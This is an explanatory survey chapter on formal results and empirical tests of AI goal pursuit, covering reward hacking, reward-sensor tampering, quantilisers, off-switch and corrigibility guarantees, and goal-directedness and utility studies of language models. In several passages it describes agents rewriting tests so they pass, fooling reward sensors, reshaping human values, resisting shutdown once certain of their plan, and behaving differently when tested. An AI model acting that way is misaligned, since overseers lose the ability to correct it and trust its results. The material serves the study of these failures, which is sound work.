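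A more encouraging theorem applies when the agent is penalised for departing from a default policy, as in Ortega and colleagues' free energy. Some combination of proxy and penalty strength then does better than the default, however little information the proxy contains. In the recommendation example, a penalty of the right strength would stop the system near the second row, but the theorem doesn't give that strength.

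### When improving a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy can never make the true result worse. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are **hackable** if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

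A proxy reward and the true reward are **unhackable** if no change in behaviour raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

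This changes when chance is involved. One robot might clean the attic with a probability of 10% and otherwise do nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. Under the second proxy, their expected values are 0.1 and 0, but for the owner they are 0.1 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when policies may randomise. In a finite problem with a fixed environment, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For policies that may depend on the whole history, the argument goes as follows:

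1. If the rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best for both and some policy is worst for both.
2. By mixing the best and the worst, one can match any other policy's true reward, and one can also match its proxy reward.
3. If the two matches need different probabilities, a mixture halfway between them ranks above the policy on one reward and below it on the other.
4. The probabilities must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards give the same ranking.

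Considering only policies within some margin of the best doesn't help. Non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist if the set of policies is finite, but a robot that can freely choose the probability of each action has infinitely many policies.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the order of two policies even slightly, and even if no training process would ever produce those policies. A proof of optimality concerns only the policy the agent ends up with, so a weaker condition may be more useful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and calls it hackable if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The recommendation system's fall from 16 to 14.14 would count. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate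 Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, rewards corrected with feedback avoid this kind of failure.

### An agent that is part of its environment

The standard definitions place a robot's reward sensor, processor and memory outside the environment, although its actions can change all three. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to change them.

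An agent whose predictions are right can still fool its reward sensor, as the cleaning robot does when it holds a photograph in front of its camera. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this self-delusion and argues that "model-based" utility functions avoid it. These functions score the state of the world in the agent's learned model instead of the signals the agent receives. The floor behind the photograph is still dirty in that model, so the photograph doesn't raise the score. Someone still has to identify what represents a clean floor in the model, and Hibbard expects future systems to learn models too complex for people to understand.

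Hibbard would have the agent learn what people value from data about them. This creates another way to cheat, because the agent could change people until they approve of whatever is easiest to provide. To prevent this, he proposes a utility function that scores the world at one time by the values people hold at another. If future outcomes are scored by people's current values, the agent gains nothing by changing what people value later.

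Damage to the processor is harder to represent. AIXI can consider a world where its motors stop responding, because some computable environments ignore the agent's actions after a certain event. But its calculation of value assumes that AIXI itself will choose the best action in every later cycle, so it cannot consider that walking past a strong magnet might leave different software in control. Similarly, a robot whose memory of ten cycles has been overwritten will act on a history that never happened.

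The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, Joint AIXI, whose hypotheses generate the whole history, including actions. In one environment they consider, the reward is 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. Ordinary AIXI has a hypothesis for this environment and learns to predict the rewards. But on some sequence of actions, Joint AIXI keeps giving the correct reward a probability noticeably below 1, however long it observes.

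Wyeth and Hutter choose this sequence, which no program could produce, to cause the failure. They don't know whether Joint AIXI would ever act this way, so the theorem doesn't establish that the agent would do badly when choosing its own actions. They also prove that rescaling Joint AIXI's probabilities to add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Another variant, reflective AIXI, removes the mismatch by using a larger class of hypotheses that includes the agent itself. It still assumes unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open how it would treat improvements to its own program.

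Treating the agent as separate from its environment can also lead to worse outcomes when nothing damages the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. An agent defects if it treats its twin's choice as independent of its own. The twin does the same, so both do worse than if they had cooperated. An agent whose hypotheses can link the two choices can expect more from cooperating than from defecting.

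### Quantilisers

Since extreme optimisation makes a flawed goal more dangerous, an agent could deliberately stop short of the maximum. Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do this, the **quantiliser**. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces her work, gives the example of a maximiser that is told to win money on the stock market and pursues this goal regardless of whether it causes a crash.

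A quantiliser starts from a trusted default, such as the range of trades that human professionals make. It ranks the possible actions by utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the default's probability, and draws one of these at random in proportion to the default. With 1,000 equally likely trades and $q = 0.01$, it picks one of the ten best, so each of those becomes 100 times as likely as before. In general, if the default takes action $x$ with probability $Q(x)$, the quantiliser takes it with probability $P(x) \le Q(x)/q$. For any cost $c(x)$ that is never negative, it follows that

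$$\sum_x P(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x)$$

If the default's expected cost is 0.000001 and $q$ is 0.01, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 0.0001. A maximiser would take a disastrous action with certainty if its flawed utility function ranked that action first.

The bound covers every such harm, so nobody has to define the harm in advance, as a bound on a specified harm relative to a world model would require. The quantiliser also maximises expected utility under the constraint that no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is by default. It does so by putting as much probability on the best actions as the constraint allows.

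Ortega's penalty for leaving the default doesn't provide this limit if utilities can be very wrong. For example, a disastrous action might have a default probability of one in a million and a mistaken utility of 10, while all other utilities lie between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 5$, the penalised agent would take it almost every time, while the quantiliser would take it at most once in 10,000 decisions.

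The bound is useful only if the default is safe, and the designers may not know the default's expected harm. If human traders cause a crash once in 1,000 trades, a quantiliser with $q = 0.001$ has no useful guarantee. The calculation must also count harms without subtracting gains, because otherwise a default that includes disasters could have an expected harm of zero.

Quantilisation can also fail through repetition. If the bound on harm is 0.0001 per decision, the bound on total harm after 10,000 decisions is 1. Drawing a whole plan from the default instead would bound the plan's total harm, but this requires a trusted distribution over long plans. Many quantilisers acting together could also be harmful. A large sale may be harmless when one trader in 1,000 makes it but cause a crash when a tenth of them do, so the harm measured under the default no longer applies.

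Safety also limits what the agent can achieve. If only one default action in a million would cure a disease, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ finds the cure at most once in 10,000 attempts.

### Guarantees that people can switch the agent off

A wrong goal can also be tolerable if people can correct it in time. Researchers call an agent **corrigible** if it accepts shutdown and modification. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that uncertainty about the goal can give an expected-value maximiser a reason to accept shutdown. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.2, while waiting for an owner who would stop only a bad plan has an expected value of 0.6. But if the robot becomes certain that the plan is good, even when it isn't, it no longer expects to gain anything by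 waiting.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) seeks a guarantee that doesn't depend on such uncertainty. He first argues that no single reward function can ensure corrigibility in every environment that allows tampering. In his construction, one action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward, while shutdown yields 0 forever.

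His proposed agent adds up five weighted scores, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that the lower scores can't outweigh waiting. For example, the weights could be 14, 7, 6, 5 and 1, with a task score between −1 and 1. The first score is 1 for waiting and −1 for anything else, so waiting earns 28 points more than not waiting. The other four scores together can make a difference of at most 26.

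For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits and tells the truth. With learned scores and imperfect planning, the probability of failure is at most proportional to the learning and planning errors. The agent still maximises one number, but the earlier impossibility result does not apply because the theorems assume that the agent is always evaluated by the original five scores, which no action can overwrite. This assumption rules out the reward tampering that makes the problem hard.

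Nayebi also proves that corrigibility doesn't ensure good results. An agent that waits for approval will carry out a harmful plan if a careless person approves it. His guarantee of benefit assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever the expected result is worse than shutdown.

The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it first appears. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the combined weight of the scores. One of these margins is smaller than the fourth weight, and the combined weight is more than four times the fourth weight. Together these conditions require

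$$\frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma} < 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma < \frac19$$

An agent this short-sighted gives the next round less than 11% of the weight of the current one. The bound on the probability of failure also grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so with $\gamma = 0.05$, ten rounds multiply the error by more than 500 billion. The guarantee of benefit holds only if the task goes as well as possible in every safe history, and even then it allows no error.

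A reader of Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, objected that ranked priorities work only if the agent is short-sighted. An agent that plans far ahead can nearly always do something to make its first priority slightly more secure, so it never gets to the second. Nayebi replied that the four safety scores cover only the current step, and only the task score includes later ones. The reader accepted this but pointed out that developers would still have to train a real system to apply its safety scores only to the current step.

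An attacker could also replace the five scores. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever misbehave. Jilk proved a similar result for agents in general. Nayebi argues that checking a limited number of rounds is feasible, but an agent programmed to misbehave in round 1,001 would pass a check of the first 1,000.

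## Measuring goal pursuit in existing AI systems

Existing AI systems are optimal in a trivial sense, since every policy is Pareto optimal when all computable environments are possible, and every deterministic policy maximises some utility function. A useful proof would have to fix a narrower class of environments, a prior and a utility function in advance, and then show that billions of trained parameters implement the best policy for them. The theorems about AIXI, Thompson sampling and the mail sorter concern agents that people designed around such a specification. A language model gets its policy from training instead, so researchers mostly run tests to find out how well it pursues goals.

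These tests measure different things. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug so that some software passes its tests.

- It may have consistent stated preferences, and choose "the software works" over "the software crashes" however often somebody asks.
- It may pursue its assigned task effectively, and use all its skill to make the tests pass.
- It may pursue the goal its developers meant, which was to get rid of the bug.

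None of these implies the others. For example, an agent that rewrites the tests so they pass is pursuing its assigned task effectively but leaves the bug in place.

### Predicting a mouse

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

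They start with a utility function $U$ and find the most random policy that achieves each possible level of expected utility. For a single decision, such a policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]}$. This is the free-energy agent's formula with a default that gives every action the same probability. A $\beta$ of zero produces random behaviour, and a high $\beta$ produces nearly optimal behaviour. MEG measures how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the agent's actions than a uniform guess among the $n$ available actions:

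$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac1n\right)\right]$$

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best-fitting policy also runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, so its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference, 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always gets the cheese and 0 for one that moves at random.

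MEG doesn't measure how close a policy is to optimal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from the utility function. An optimal policy can also score low if the task is easy. Suppose a mouse has four possible moves and always makes the same one, which reaches the cheese. If no other move reaches the cheese, its MEG is log 4, or 1.39. If three of the four moves reach the cheese, its MEG is only log(4/3), or 0.29, because success is then weak evidence that the mouse was trying. In MacDermott and colleagues' simulated world of 40 squares, the scores of optimal policies likewise fell as the goal area grew.

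If nobody knows an agent's utility function, one can search a whole class of them for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The result depends heavily on which variables the utility functions may refer to. If they may refer to the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function fits any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little. Testers have to choose other variables, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese, and they will miss any goal that concerns a variable they left out.

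*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical objections to this definition and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MEG is well defined once someone has chosen the variables and the environment, so the objection seems most damaging to claims about how goal-directed a system is in general. MEG may also be infeasible to compute outside small simulations, because it requires running other policies in the same environment.

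### Abilities that models don't use

A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

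A score of 1 means full use of the relevant abilities, and 0 means a result no better than random actions would produce.

The tasks take place in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It may measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers separately ask it to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. They then simulate full use of this ability:

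1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's attempts at the tower task.
2. Add to each height an error drawn from the model's record on the estimation task.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and record their true combined height.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulation gives 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm. The model's score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. Other tasks require the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build those towers while 20% of its actions go wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupt it.

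Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was too small to be certain of. The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only one step of a larger task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still fell short.

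Long prompts don't seem to explain most of this. When the researchers led Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the steps themselves. But a low score may not indicate weak goal pursuit. Developers often train models to be brief, and such a model may act as if the task penalised each measurement, although it doesn't.

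A score of 1 doesn't establish optimality either, because a model that is bad at measuring can make full use of what ability it has and still build the wrong tower. Several models scored 1 on dividing the blocks but less on other tasks, so a full score on one task doesn't guarantee a full score on another. The tested models are also old now. The researchers tried models that reason at length before answering, but couldn't evaluate them systematically because these models often made up the environment's responses.

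### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a language model's choices fit a single utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated most prompts ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

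They then gave each outcome $x$ a normally distributed utility with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. The test is whether utilities fitted to some of the choices predict the rest.

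The main text gives a count of 18 open and 5 proprietary models, but an appendix lists 28 open ones. The open models range from Qwen models with about half a billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, and the proprietary ones include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fit improved with scale, which the researchers mostly measured by score on a general knowledge test. For the largest models, the probability of a preference cycle among three random outcomes fell below 1%.

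To test the expected-utility formula, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries such as "50% chance of \$100, 50% chance of \$0" among the options. If a model follows the formula, a lottery's fitted utility equals the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The difference between the two was smaller in larger models. The fitting method doesn't guarantee that the two will agree, because it bases the distances between utilities on how often the model chose one outcome over another. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time, which is well above chance but short of the 100% expected of a utility maximiser.

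### Order, wording and cycles

The order of the options affected some answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so these answers count as a 50–50 choice, which they interpret as indifference. Averaging made the utilities better at predicting other choices. But a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, and if the models have preferential gaps, a single utility function is the wrong way to represent their preferences.

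The same paper reports that utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, changed the labels or placed them within software logs. These checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes themselves. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should never choose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. In June 2026 they reported the following shares of comparisons that passed:

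| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made every model more coherent, but the largest model was less coherent than the mid-sized one, contrary to the trend in *Utility Engineering*. The measure is strict, since choosing one version 10 times out of 20 and the next 9 times counts as a failure. It can also be too lenient, because a model that always answers "A" picks every version exactly half the time and passes perfectly.

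*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for structure in the inconsistencies in language models' preferences. In September 2026, the researchers tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Significant inconsistencies remained when they held the wording and order fixed.

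The proposed explanation is that a model switches between several orderings, each consistent in itself, which can produce cycles just as majority votes on a board can. A mixture of orderings often predicted the choices better than a single ordering did. But the mixture needn't reflect competing values, since Qwen 2.5 14B's choices about half-lives took the equivalent of more than four orderings to describe, even though such questions have right answers.

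Their statistical test is also less damaging to *Utility Engineering* than it looks. The test assumes that if a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it chooses A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Mazeika's formula can violate this because it gives each outcome's utility its own variance. Suppose the mean utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, and only A's utility varies, with a standard deviation of 3. Then B always beats C, but A beats B only 57% of the time and C only 63%. However, the formula cannot produce a real cycle, so the one among the athlete, the executive and the old woman does count against it.

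Numerical answers have problems too. Somebody who would pay \$30 for one item and \$20 for another should pay \$10 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues checked such relations in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026) and concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the models' answers. The models were estimating what a person would pay, so their answers don't directly concern the models' own preferences.

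### From stated preferences to work

Even a perfect fit would describe only how a model answers questions about outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the same preferences influence the model's work. They first repeated the utility fit in June 2026 on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average. Chawla and colleagues' finding of cycles is compatible with this result, because a single ordering can predict most choices and still fail systematically on the rest.

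The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. Other language models judged the two texts without knowing which version each came from.

The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%), so the incentive made little or no difference. The models could have done better work, because adding a direct appeal for effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, with a clear improvement in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Promising to fund something harmful lowered the win rate to 40.5%, compared with a prompt that named no sponsor.

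So consistent stated preferences don't imply that a model will work to satisfy them. The experiment doesn't fully rule out that the models maximise these utilities, because an agent that didn't believe in the sponsor would have no reason to try harder. But *Utility Engineering* alone isn't enough evidence that a model will work towards its highest-ranked outcomes.

Evidence that a model pursues its assigned task is similarly limited. Everitt and colleagues measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Testers can find out whether an agent pursues what its designers meant only in situations where that differs from the prompted goal, such as a coding task in which the agent could edit the tests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as systems become more capable, success alone becomes "an increasingly weak signal of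 alignment". A system with the wrong goal may behave helpfully because doing so serves that goal for now.

### What a finite test can refute

A test can refute an exactly stated optimality claim. A cycle of preferences that persists over many repetitions refutes the hypothesis that one utility function plus independent noise explains the choices, unless defenders of the hypothesis redescribe the outcomes. A policy is not Bayes-optimal for a given prior and utility function if another policy reliably achieves higher average utility under that prior. One bad result isn't enough, since a Bayes-optimal policy may do badly in some environments. Pareto optimality is harder to refute because the rival policy must do at least as well in every environment of the class. Testers can check this for a short list of environments, but an infinite class requires a proof.

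No finite number of successful tests can show that a policy is optimal in all environments, because a policy that makes the best choice after every tested history may still make a terrible one after an untested history.

Testers can establish the weaker result that an agent is close to maximising expected value if they draw episodes at random from the prior and know the highest average that any policy could achieve. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, the best possible average is 0.95, and the agent averages 0.94 over 10,000 independent episodes. With 95% confidence, its true average is within about 0.024 of the best. For most realistic tasks, nobody knows the best possible average, and calculating it can be as hard as finding the optimal policy.

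Such a bound also applies only to episodes drawn the same way as the test episodes. People who use a system will give it other tasks, and the system may behave differently when it is being tested. Even without those differences, an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that causes a disaster in one of every 100,000 episodes on average has a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 test episodes without one.
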